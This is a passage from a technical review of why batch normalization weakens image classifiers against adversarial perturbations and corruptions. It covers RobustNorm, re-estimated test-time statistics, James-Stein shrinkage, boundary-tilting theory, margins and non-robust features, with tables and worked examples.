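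They chose $p = 0.2$ because training converged quickly with it. A learned scale and shift follow, as in BN. A second version uses the stored mean from training and takes only the range from the test batch. They reasoned that dividing by the range suppresses extreme activations, which earlier work had linked to vulnerability.

Because the power is so small, RobustNorm normalizes much less than BN does. For a channel with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, the range is 6 and $6^{0.2}$ is 1.43, so RobustNorm's outputs run from −2.10 to 2.10. For a second channel with values 100 times smaller, BN returns the same outputs as for the first, but RobustNorm's outputs run only from −0.053 to 0.053. A disturbance of 0.1 in the second channel shifts BN's output by 4.5 and RobustNorm's by 0.18. RobustNorm thus keeps channels with little variation small, and disturbances in them affect later layers less.

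The next table compares accuracy under PGD. The RobustNorm figures for CIFAR-10 come from a separate set of results, in which the BN baselines were one to five points lower than those in the table.

| Data and network | BN, stored statistics | BN, batch statistics | RobustNorm | RobustNorm, stored mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-38 | 25.5% | 52.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.1% | 55.1% | 67.5% | 72.1% |
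| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 63.6% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 53.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.4% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 18.7% |

On ImageNet, RobustNorm did little better than BN with batch statistics. It did much better on CIFAR-10, but those networks were trained with RobustNorm from the start, so their weights differ from those of the BN networks. The advantage may come from the weights, which makes it poor evidence about outdated statistics. The version with a stored mean scored about as well as the version with a fresh mean, which also suggests that outdated statistics may not explain the advantage.

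RobustNorm's robustness also varied greatly with the attack. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which penalizes the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with RobustNorm to 32.2%. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), the journal version of the paper, keeps the hypothesis and presents RobustNorm as "first steps towards a solution".

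### Attacks against stored and batch statistics

A network that uses batch statistics is a different classifier from the same network with stored statistics. The 5-point drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the two disagree even on ordinary images. If an attacker computes gradients with stored statistics and the network under test uses batch statistics, the test becomes a transfer attack between two networks with shared weights. Some perturbations would then fail simply because the target had changed.

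A proper white-box attack would compute its gradients through the batch statistics. This is harder because altering one image changes the mean and variance used to normalize all 128 images in the batch, and the gradient must include those effects. Awais and colleagues do not state which statistics their attacks used, so the gain in their experiment may be partly or largely an artefact.

The experiment also assumes that every image in the batch is under attack. If an attacker submits one image among 127 clean ones, a shift in that image's channel mean changes the batch mean by only 1/128 as much. Statistics recomputed from the batch would then be almost the same as the stored ones and could correct very little.

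*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports the opposite result, that re-estimating the statistics from adversarial images lowered robustness. The paper gives no figures or details of the attack, so the conflict is hard to resolve, but a difference in how the two groups computed their attacks could explain it.

Results for related defences are another reason for caution. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a range of defences that optimize something at test time. Under carefully designed attacks, none was significantly better than a static defence, and some weakened the underlying model.

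### Re-estimated statistics under common corruptions

Common corruptions such as fog and sensor noise do not depend on the classifier, so they avoid the main difficulty with attacks. In 2020, three groups tested re-estimating the batch statistics on corrupted images, and all found large gains.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, took ImageNet classifiers already trained with BN and recomputed the statistics separately for each corruption type and severity. They used no labels and left the weights alone. For small samples they mixed the stored mean $\bar\mu$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of $n$ test images:

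$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\bar\mu + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t ,$$

and they mixed the variances in the same way. The number $N$ sets how many test images the stored value counts for. With all 50,000 test images and $N = 0$, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Its mean corruption error, which is relative to AlexNet's, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. A single image with $N = 16$ was enough to lower it to 71.4%, and most of the gain came within 16 to 32 images. All 25 architectures in the torchvision library improved, often by about 10 points.

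They also trained comparison networks without BN. The table gives mean corruption error, so lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixup, no normalization | 72.0% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Group normalization | 72.4% | 67.6% | 65.4% |
| BN, stored statistics | 76.7% | 69.0% | 69.3% |
| BN, re-estimated statistics | 62.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% |

With stored statistics, BN was slightly worse than no normalization, by 0.8 to 4.7 points, but it was clearly better once the statistics were re-estimated. Schneider and colleagues concluded that BN itself is not the reason networks are susceptible to corruptions. In their view, the activations of other networks shift too, but the parameters absorb the shift, which leaves no simple way to correct it. The comparison favours BN, since only the network with re-estimated statistics had access to the corrupted images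 before classifying them.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics for every test batch and obtained a mean corruption error of 60.28% with ResNet-50. They recorded the outputs of BN layers in a ResNet-20 and found that corrupted images pushed them outside the range seen in training and that recomputing the statistics brought them back. Recomputing the statistics for only the last BN layer gave worse performance than keeping all the stored ones, so the earlier layers matter. *Revisiting Batch Normalization* reports a similar pattern for a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where re-estimating the statistics in only the first third of the network raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, while doing so in only the last third raised it to 74.5%.

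That paper used 32 images for each corruption and severity. Re-estimating the statistics in all layers raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 to 83.1%, about the same as the 83.2% of the same network trained with instance normalization. BN therefore did worse than instance normalization on these images because of its stored statistics.

The benefit depended strongly on the type of corruption. The following accuracies are for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at the middle severity. The last column gives the accuracy of networks trained on each corruption, which serves as a rough ceiling.

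| Corruption | Stored | Re-estimated | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Shot noise | 46.3% | 63.7% | 88.4% |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |

Correcting the statistics helped most on noisy images, which is consistent with how noise affects a channel. Suppose a channel has variance 5 on clean images and independent noise adds another 5. Dividing by the stored standard deviation of 2.24 gives outputs with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1. Re-estimating the variance on the noisy images brings it back to 1. On CIFAR-10, correcting only the variance worked better than correcting both the mean and the variance, with ResNet-20 averaging 79.3% accuracy over all corruptions compared with 73.0%. On ImageNet, however, correcting either one alone reduced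 accuracy.

Rescaling cannot separate the image from the noise, since it shrinks both equally. This may be why re-estimation closed only about half of the gap under Gaussian noise, raising accuracy from 33.4% to 62.3% when 87.6% was possible. The remaining 25-point gap must be due to the weights. Galloway and colleagues found that, among corruptions, BN reduced accuracy most consistently under noise, and outdated statistics probably explain a good part of those losses.

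### Small, mixed and shared batches

Re-estimation can avoid the undesirable dependence of each prediction on the rest of the batch. Nado and colleagues stored the statistics of the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, and performance fell only marginally. With stored statistics, the layer is again a fixed affine map, so the network can classify each image independently. The gain therefore comes from using constants suited to the corruption.

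*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out that re-estimating the batch statistics typically requires many test images from the same distribution, preferably of several classes. If all the images in a batch show dogs, a channel's mean partly reflects what dogs look like, and subtracting it removes information the classifier needs.

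Mixing corruptions also weakens the method. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruption types and severities together, re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Networks with group normalization and Fixup had errors of 57.3% and 56.8%, respectively, on the same images. Nado and colleagues still saw better calibration (a closer match between a network's confidence and its accuracy) with up to 19 corruption types at once.

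Replacing the stored statistics can lower accuracy when they already fit the input. On ImageNet-v2, a newer test set collected to resemble the original, it lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%. Replacing the statistics also helped little, or increased error, in networks first trained on a very large dataset. It reduced the corruption error of a ResNeXt-101 (a variant of ResNet) by 9.9 points after training on ImageNet alone, but by only 0.1 points if the network had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. For a larger version trained that way, the error rose by 1.6 points.

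Research on test-time adaptation has since moved beyond replacing means and variances. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes methods that update a model's parameters on the incoming images by making its predictions more confident, training it on its own predictions, or rewarding consistent predictions. Researchers still use the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as benchmarks. When images from several users share a batch, an attacker can exploit the shared statistics or updates to change the predictions for other users' images.

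### The James-Stein estimator

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, tried to improve the estimates themselves. They used a classical result in statistics about estimating several means at once. If $X$ is one noisy observation of a list $\theta$ of $p$ means, with independent normal errors of variance 1, the obvious estimate of $\theta$ is $X$ itself. The James-Stein estimator pulls every entry towards zero:

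$$\hat\theta = \Big(1-\frac{p-2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}\Big)X .$$

For $p \ge 3$, its expected total squared error is smaller than that of $X$, whatever the true means are. A BN layer estimates one mean per channel, so Ivolgina and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the channel means. For the variances they used a related estimator:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat\sigma^2 + kV ,$$

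where $n$ is the number of values per channel, $V$ is the geometric mean of all the channels' variances and $k$ is a small constant. They argue that a larger variance lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

For most channels this correction is tiny. With 64 channels and 8,192 values in each, the largest possible $k$ in the formula is about 0.0005. The correction matters mainly for channels with very low variance, where BN can amplify a disturbance most. If a channel's variance were 10,000 times smaller than $V$, the correction would raise its estimate nearly sixfold. For channels with a variance above about $3.9V$, the formula slightly lowers the estimate, so the claim about the Lipschitz constant does not hold for every channel.

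The paper's main theorem extends the James-Stein result to observations $X + Y$, where $Y$ is the attack. It assumes that $Y$ has mean zero, is independent of the data and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. The last assumption is reasonable because the perturbation's size is limited. But an attacker computes the perturbation from the image, so it is not independent of the data, and its average effect on a channel need not be zero. The theorem therefore fits random noise better than an attack. Its proof also applies Jensen's inequality to $1/x$ in the wrong direction, so the result is unproved even for noise. Even if the estimated means were more accurate, that would not guarantee more correct labels.

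The experiments did show large gains. These figures are for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 64.

| Layer | Clean | 3% noise | One-step attack, limit 0.03 | PGD, limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BN | 81.7% | 30.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Shrinkage of means only | 80.6% | 54.2% | 26.8% | 13.7% |
| Earlier method, one formula for both | 79.8% | 58.7% | 38.3% | 28.6% |
| James-Stein BN | 80.8% | 61.7% | 43.3% | 32.1% |

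The theorem does not cover this noise, whose stated density is that of a Cauchy distribution. Extreme values are so frequent in that distribution that its variance is infinite.

The PGD attack was also weak, since its five steps of 1/255 could move a pixel value by at most 0.02, less than the smallest limit tested. James-Stein BN's accuracy still fell to 8.4% at a limit of 0.3, which suggests that the attack started from random points within the limit. If so, most of the perturbation at the larger limits was random noise. The standard BN baseline is also unusually fragile. By comparison, Awais and colleagues' ResNet-20 kept 48.3% accuracy under the one-step attack with a limit of 0.02.

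Ivolgina and colleagues did not test a network without BN, so their results cannot show whether better estimates close the gap between networks with and without it. They also do not say whether their layers used stored or batch statistics at test time. Since they trained a separate network for each method, the gains could come from better statistics or from different weights.

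## Tilted decision boundaries

Correcting the stored statistics recovers only part of the accuracy that networks with batch normalization (BN) lose, so some of the fragility must come from their weights. One proposal is that normalization puts a classifier's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, too close to the data. This proposal draws on *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), which is about linear classifiers and does not test BN.

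Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the classifier's score. Tanay and Griffin began by objecting that the score of the unmodified image is also a sum over pixels and grows just as fast as pixels are added. To check this, they enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for a wide gap between two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the classifier fail on 99% of test digits took an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They concluded that the number of pixels matters less than the distance between the boundary and the data.

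### The nearest-centroid boundary and the deviation angle

A linear classifier computes $w\cdot x + b$ and predicts a class from the sign. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the weight vector $w$. The simplest example, the nearest-centroid classifier, assigns each image to the class whose mean image is closer, so its weight vector points along the line joining the two class means and its boundary crosses that line at the midpoint. The deviation angle $\delta$ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line.

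To measure how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are, Tanay and Griffin reflect the mean $i$ of one class through the boundary. The mirror image $m(i)$ is the nearest point that receives the opposite score. If it lies close to $i$, a small change has produced a confident error. If it lies at the other class mean $j$, the change has turned one typical image into a typical image of the other class, which is hardly an error at all. They define adversarial strength as

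$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\lVert j-m(i)\rVert}{\lVert i-m(i)\rVert}\right),$$

which runs from zero to a right angle.

When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class means, this strength equals the deviation angle. Let each mean lie at distance $a$ from the midpoint. Reflection through the boundary preserves that distance, so $i$, $j$ and $m(i)$ lie on a circle, with $i$ and $j$ at opposite ends of a diameter. The triangle they form therefore has a right angle at $m(i)$. The side from $i$ to $m(i)$ runs along $w$ and has length $2a\cos\delta$, and the side from $m(i)$ to $j$ has length $2a\sin\delta$. The ratio of the second length to the first is $\tan\delta$, so $s=\delta$.

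If the boundary lies off-centre, the two classes differ. Moving an untilted boundary halfway towards one class mean gives a strength of 45 degrees for the nearer class and 18 degrees for the other. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, later derived a relation that holds wherever the boundary lies, provided that both classes have the same number of images:

$$\text{mean distance to the boundary} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert j-i\rVert\cos\delta .$$

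Distances for misclassified images count as negative. The nearest-centroid classifier has the largest possible mean distance. A deviation of 60 degrees halves it, and a deviation close to 90 degrees reduces it to almost zero.

### Tilting along a direction of low variance

A tilted boundary can lie this close to the data without misclassifying many images if the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. If every image has the same value along some direction $z$, then rotating the weight vector towards $z$ and adjusting the bias to match shrinks every score by the same positive factor. No prediction changes, but each image is now closer to the boundary.

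With a little variance along $z$, a few predictions change. For data that follow a normal distribution, with variance $v_z$ along $z$ and $v_\perp$ along the untilted part of the weight vector, Tanay and Griffin give the share that changes when the inclination towards $z$ goes from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_0\right)\right].$$

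In the paper's example, tilting a boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along a direction $z$ with a millionth of the variance of the other direction changes only 0.2% of predictions. The same tilt would change 40% if the variances were equal and 17% if their ratio were 1 to 100. If $z$ is perpendicular to the line between the class means and the boundary has no other tilt, the mean distance to the boundary falls to less than a sixth of its starting value.

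If the data have directions of low variance, almost any linear classifier therefore has a tilted counterpart that classifies the data in nearly the same way but has much stronger adversarial examples. The existence of these tilted classifiers doesn't explain why a learning algorithm would produce one.

### Regularization and rescaling on MNIST

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. The boundary may have to tilt for a few awkward training images to be classified correctly. Their 2018 article explains how L2 regularization, or weight decay, prevents this. The score equals $\lVert w\rVert$ times the signed distance to the boundary. When $\lVert w\rVert$ is large, the usual training losses penalize almost only the misclassified images. When it is small, the losses are nearly linear in all the distances, so lowering them amounts to raising the mean distance, which is greatest when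 there is no tilt ($\delta=0$).

The 2016 paper illustrates this with artificial images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black for one class and white for the other. When 5% of the images were replaced with pure noise, an SVM with regularization still found nearly the nearest-centroid boundary, with a training error of 2.2%. An SVM without regularization had zero training error, but its boundary was strongly tilted. In tests on the 3s and 7s of MNIST with seven levels of regularization, the deviation angle rose steadily as the penalty weakened.

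The table gives deviation angles as fractions of a right angle. The last column, calculated from the 2018 formula, shows the mean distance to the boundary as a fraction of the mean distance for the nearest-centroid classifier.

| Data and training | Deviation angle | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, regularized | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| Half-noise images, unregularized | 0.97 | 4.7% |
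| MNIST, strongest regularization | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| MNIST, weakest regularization | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| MNIST, pixelwise normalization | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| MNIST, whitening | 1.00 | under 1% |

Test error on MNIST was lowest at an intermediate level of regularization. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and low-variance directions increasingly dominated the weight vector. The SVM never used directions with no variance, because they cannot help it fit the data. The 2018 article reports the same experiment for every pair of digits. The tilt was strongest for pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s.

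The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to BN. Pixelwise normalization puts all pixels on a common scale. Whitening rotates the data onto uncorrelated directions, then rescales each direction to unit variance. For each type of preprocessing, Tanay and Griffin chose the regularization that performed best, then converted the weights to apply to raw pixels. Test error was 1.2% with pixelwise normalization and 1.5% with whitening, slightly lower than without preprocessing. However, both boundaries were more tilted than any the SVM learned from raw pixels.

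The cause is that rescaling changes what the penalty applies to. If $s_k$ is the standard deviation of pixel $k$ and the classifier sees $x_k/s_k$, then a weight $w'_k$ on the rescaled pixel acts as a weight $w_k = w'_k/s_k$ on the original one. The L2 penalty becomes

$$\sum_k (w'_k)^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,w_k^2 .$$

A large weight on a pixel that hardly varies now incurs almost no penalty. After pixelwise normalization, a few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weight vector, and an attacker could change the prediction without altering the digit itself. Whitening was worse because rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and rescaling magnified these traces enormously. A perturbation with a norm of about $10^{-18}$ was then enough to change a prediction. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid this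 extreme case. The constant $c$ in BN's formula has a similar effect.

### A constructed example with two coordinates

In a hypothetical example, two equally common classes have means $(1, 0.02)$ and $(-1, -0.02)$. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate varies much less than the first but separates the classes better, because each class mean is two standard deviations from zero rather than one.

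The nearest-centroid classifier weights the coordinates 1 to 0.02, so the second has almost no effect on its decisions. The classifier's accuracy is about 84%, and each class mean lies 1.00 from the boundary.

Now divide each coordinate by its total standard deviation, which includes the gap between the classes. These values are $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=1.41$ and $\sqrt{0.01^2+0.02^2}=0.0224$. The class means become plus and minus $(0.71, 0.89)$, and the nearest-centroid rule uses those numbers as weights. Converted back to the original coordinates, the weights are $0.71/1.41=0.5$ and $0.89/0.0224=40$, so the distance from a class mean to the boundary is

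$$\frac{0.5\times 1+40\times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.5^2+40^2}} = 0.0325 .$$

| Nearest-centroid rule | Original coordinates | Rescaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Distance from class mean to boundary | 1.00 | 0.0325 |
| Deviation angle, share of a right angle | 0 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy under the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.05 | 83% | 14% |

The rescaled rule is better if clean accuracy is all that matters. Rescaling exposes the fragile coordinate, but it would also make a classifier easier to train. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough for the direction in which the data vary most, so it learns slowly in directions where they vary little. The ratio of the largest to the smallest variance in any direction is about 6,700 before rescaling and 4.4 after.

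The second coordinate in this example predicts the class, so the tilt does not come from overfitting. The most accurate linear rule tilts further and reaches 98.7% accuracy. Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that fits noise in the training images, and they suspected that adversarial examples for deep networks come from overfitting. The tilt here instead comes from using a predictive but fragile coordinate, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' description of non-robust features.

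The example also depends on the learning rule. If an unregularized logistic regression has a unique best solution and training reaches it, rescaling the inputs does not change the predictions, because the weights adjust to compensate. Rescaling does affect the result when training penalizes the weights or stops before reaching the solution, or when the rule treats all coordinates alike, as nearest-centroid does.

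### From input pixels to hidden channels

BN rescales hidden channels much as pixelwise normalization rescales pixels, so the next layer may come to rely on a channel that varies little across natural images but that an attacker can easily change. But this case differs from the MNIST experiment in several ways.

Pixels have a fixed scale, whereas a channel may have low variance only because its weights are small, which is harmless. BN also normalizes each channel separately, so it resembles pixelwise normalization more than whitening. If two channels are nearly identical, their difference has low variance, and BN does not scale it up to unit variance.

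In a convolutional network, all positions in a channel share one standard deviation, so BN cannot rescale positions at the edge of the image separately, as pixelwise normalization did with edge pixels. BN is closer to pixelwise normalization in fully connected networks, where each unit has its own mean and variance. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST network was fully connected, and a single BN layer sharply reduced its robustness.

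The learned scale $\gamma$ could undo the rescaling, and so could the next layer, by giving an amplified channel small weights. In *Batch Normalization Explained*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) prove that $\gamma$ adds nothing to the set of functions a network can represent, because the neighbouring parameters can absorb it. They also found that fixing $\gamma$ at 1 and the learned shift at 0 made little or no difference to performance. So BN does not force a network to be tilted, and whether it is tilted depends on which of the available solutions training selects. Training with a loss computed on clean images does little to shrink a channel that is predictive but fragile.

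Comparing BN with other normalization layers indirectly tests whether tilt from per-channel rescaling is the main cause of the vulnerability. Layer normalization divides all channels of an image by the same number, so it preserves their relative sizes, at least before its learned scales act. BN and instance normalization bring each channel to a common size. If tilt were the main cause, layer normalization should reduce adversarial robustness much less than the other two do.

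Benz and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. In four of their seven comparisons, BN and instance normalization both scored lower under attack than layer and group normalization. But the order reversed for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Layer normalization also lowered robust accuracy every time, so per-channel rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

### The lack of direct measurements

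Awais and colleagues say that Galloway and colleagues attribute BN's vulnerability to boundary tilting, but the second version of Galloway and colleagues' paper makes a different argument and does not measure tilt. Thomas Tanay, one of its authors, has worked on boundary tilting. An appendix uses the analysis of how $\lVert w\rVert$ scales the loss, but to explain the benefits of weight decay.

Their main argument about BN is that it loses information. BN gives every unit the same mean and variance, which removes any information those quantities carried for the next layer, and it makes an image's representation depend on the rest of its mini-batch. They illustrated this by passing points from two concentric circles through a deep linear network with BN and random weights. Some points overlapped by the second layer, and the two classes were mixed by the fourteenth.

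They also trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers to separate the circles. Accuracy on test points with small random noise added was 94.8% with BN and 96.1% without it. This small difference does not show whether the boundary had tilted, moved closer in some other way or become more irregular.

Tilt is harder to measure in a deep network, partly because the decision boundary is curved. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that no single angle describes its distance from the data. Tilt can still be measured locally by replacing the linear classifier's weight vector $w$ with the gradient of the difference between two class scores at each image. An experimenter could train matched networks with and without BN and compare how much of this gradient lies in low-variance directions of the training data. No such comparison appears to have been published, so the case for tilting rests on an analogy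 with linear classifiers.

### Margins with and without batch normalization

The closest evidence from deep networks concerns margins, the gaps between classes or between the data and the boundary. In *Why does batch normalization induce the model vulnerability on adversarial images?*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that BN narrows the margin between classes in the network's high-level features. They also found that natural and medical images contain many trivial features whose weights grow under attack, and that BN enlarges these weights further. The paper's appendices list VGG16, its variant VGG-C, and ResNet18 as the networks, and the data include selected classes from ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

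The enlarged weights are not directly comparable with an SVM's weight vector, although they are reminiscent of the edge pixels that dominated Tanay and Griffin's classifier. A trained network's parameters stay fixed during an attack, so weights that grow under attack must describe how much the features contribute to a particular prediction.

A narrower margin between features does not necessarily mean a shorter distance in pixels, because that distance also depends on how the features are scaled. If BN halved the gap between two classes but also halved the response of the features to a pixel change, an attacker would need the same perturbation as before. In a small MNIST network with two units in one layer, Galloway and colleagues observed that BN made the clusters of activations larger and moved them further apart.

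Balestriero and Baraniuk reach the opposite conclusion about margins. Because the batch statistics vary during training, the decision boundary moves slightly from one batch to the next. They argue that the network therefore has to keep its boundary some distance from the training images to classify them correctly. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary moved more with batches of 16 points than with batches of 256.

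To test the idea on images, they added extra noise to a ResNet-9 with BN, which raised the variances of the batch statistics by about 15%. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 93.34% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10, from 72.22% to 72.74% on CIFAR-100 and from 96.16% to 96.41% on SVHN. A wider margin could produce these gains in clean accuracy, but so could any other form of regularization. The gains also don't show that the boundary is further away in the directions an attacker would use.

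Another reason to doubt that batch noise protects against tilting is that the random error in a channel's mean is proportional to the channel's standard deviation, so channels with little variance receive little noise. In the constructed example, with batches of 64 points, this error typically shifts the untilted boundary by 18% of its distance from the class means, and the tilted boundary by 14%. Relative to this distance, the noise would therefore disturb the fragile, tilted classifier slightly less, even though its boundary is about 31 times closer to the data.

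A network with piecewise linear activations divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function within each. In the same paper, Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that subtracting the batch mean moves the borders of these regions towards the data. Before training, it also makes the decision boundary of a two-class network pass through the data in every mini-batch. Training can then move the boundary away from the data, so this result does not determine its final position.

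Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, provide a more exact theory for a simpler case. When many classifiers fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent still tends towards a particular one, a tendency known as implicit bias. For an ordinary linear classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, it is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training point. Cao and colleagues studied a linear model with BN and centred inputs:

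$$f(x)=\gamma\,\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot x_i)^2}} .$$

"The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models and Two-layer Linear Convolutional ..." proves that gradient descent on the full training set drives a linear classifier with batch normalization towards a uniform margin, where every training point is equally far from the decision boundary. The proof requires that such a boundary exists and that the initial weights and the learning rate are small. Such a boundary almost always exists when the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training points.

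By definition, the maximum-margin boundary is at least as far from its nearest training point as any boundary with a uniform margin. A second constructed example shows that the difference can be large. One class contains the points $(1,0)$ and $(10,1)$, and the other contains $(-1,0)$ and $(-10,-1)$. The maximum-margin weight vector is $(1,0)$, and the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from its boundary and the others at 10. A uniform margin requires both points of the first class to have the same score, so the weight vector must be a multiple of $(1,-9)$. All four points then lie only 0.11 from the boundary.

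The deviation angle is 5 degrees for the maximum-margin classifier and 89 degrees for the uniform one. Equal margins require a weight vector along which the points of each class do not vary, which is the extreme case of Tanay and Griffin's low-variance direction. This gives the tilting hypothesis a better theoretical basis than the analogy with pixel normalization does, but only for linear models.

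Cao and colleagues regard the uniform margin as potentially useful, and they did not study adversarial robustness. They extended the theorem to a simple linear convolutional network and constructed two learning problems in which uniform margins give better test accuracy than the maximum margin. They also note that a linear model without BN reaches a uniform margin if it minimizes squared error, so the effect isn't unique to BN in linear models.

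The theorems describe the limit of training. Without BN, the gap to the maximum-margin solution shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while a classifier with BN approaches a uniform margin much faster. When training stops, a classifier without BN may therefore still be far from the robust solution that the theory predicts.

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability mainly to this slow convergence. The paper considers classes that overlap in high-variance features but differ clearly in low-variance ones. In its example, wing length separates most birds from insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires checking for a beak. Gradient descent learns slowly from low-variance features, so the boundary depends too much on wing length and passes close to some of the data. The paper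 proves versions of this for logistic regression and a two-layer linear network.

Their remedy is to rely more on low-variance features. This can be reconciled with Tanay and Griffin's account, which it seems to contradict, by looking at the gap between the classes instead of the variance. A low-variance feature is fragile unless the classes are further apart along it than an attacker can move an image. In the first constructed example, the class means are only 0.04 apart along the second coordinate.

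In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, much longer training and second-order optimization methods, which correct for differences in curvature, greatly improved the robustness of networks trained on clean images. Adding BN layers hindered these gains. They attribute this to a different implicit bias in networks with BN, as Cao and colleagues' theorem would suggest for the linear case. Slow convergence is an unlikely reason, because BN's rescaling usually speeds up learning along low-variance directions.

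## Reliance on non-robust features

A feature can be fragile and still predict the class well. The low-variance coordinate in the two-coordinate example was such a feature, and it made the rescaled classifier both more accurate and easier to attack. Ilyas and colleagues gave a general definition of these features and found that ordinary photographs contain many of them. Benz and colleagues conjectured that batch normalization (BN) makes a network rely more on them, which would explain why BN raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy.

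### Definitions of useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one across the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

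$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label on unmodified images, but an attacker can make the correlation negative. In the two-coordinate example, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.05 can lower the average of $y\cdot f(x)$ from 0.71 to 0.67 for the sturdy coordinate and from 0.89 to −1.34 for the fragile one.

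Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the attack. If the attack's perturbations were limited to 0.01, the fragile coordinate would still point to the right class on average and so would count as robust. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not.

### Training sets built from robust or non-robust features

A deep network's features are hard to list or remove one by one, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images instead. To build a robust data set, they trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and altered it with 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the first image. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Because the second image was chosen without regard to that label, any feature that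 the robust network ignores should be useless for predicting labels in the new set.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary ResNet-50. They then trained new networks on each set and tested these networks on unmodified and attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Training images | Training | Clean | $\ell_2$ limit 0.25 | $\ell_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
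| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
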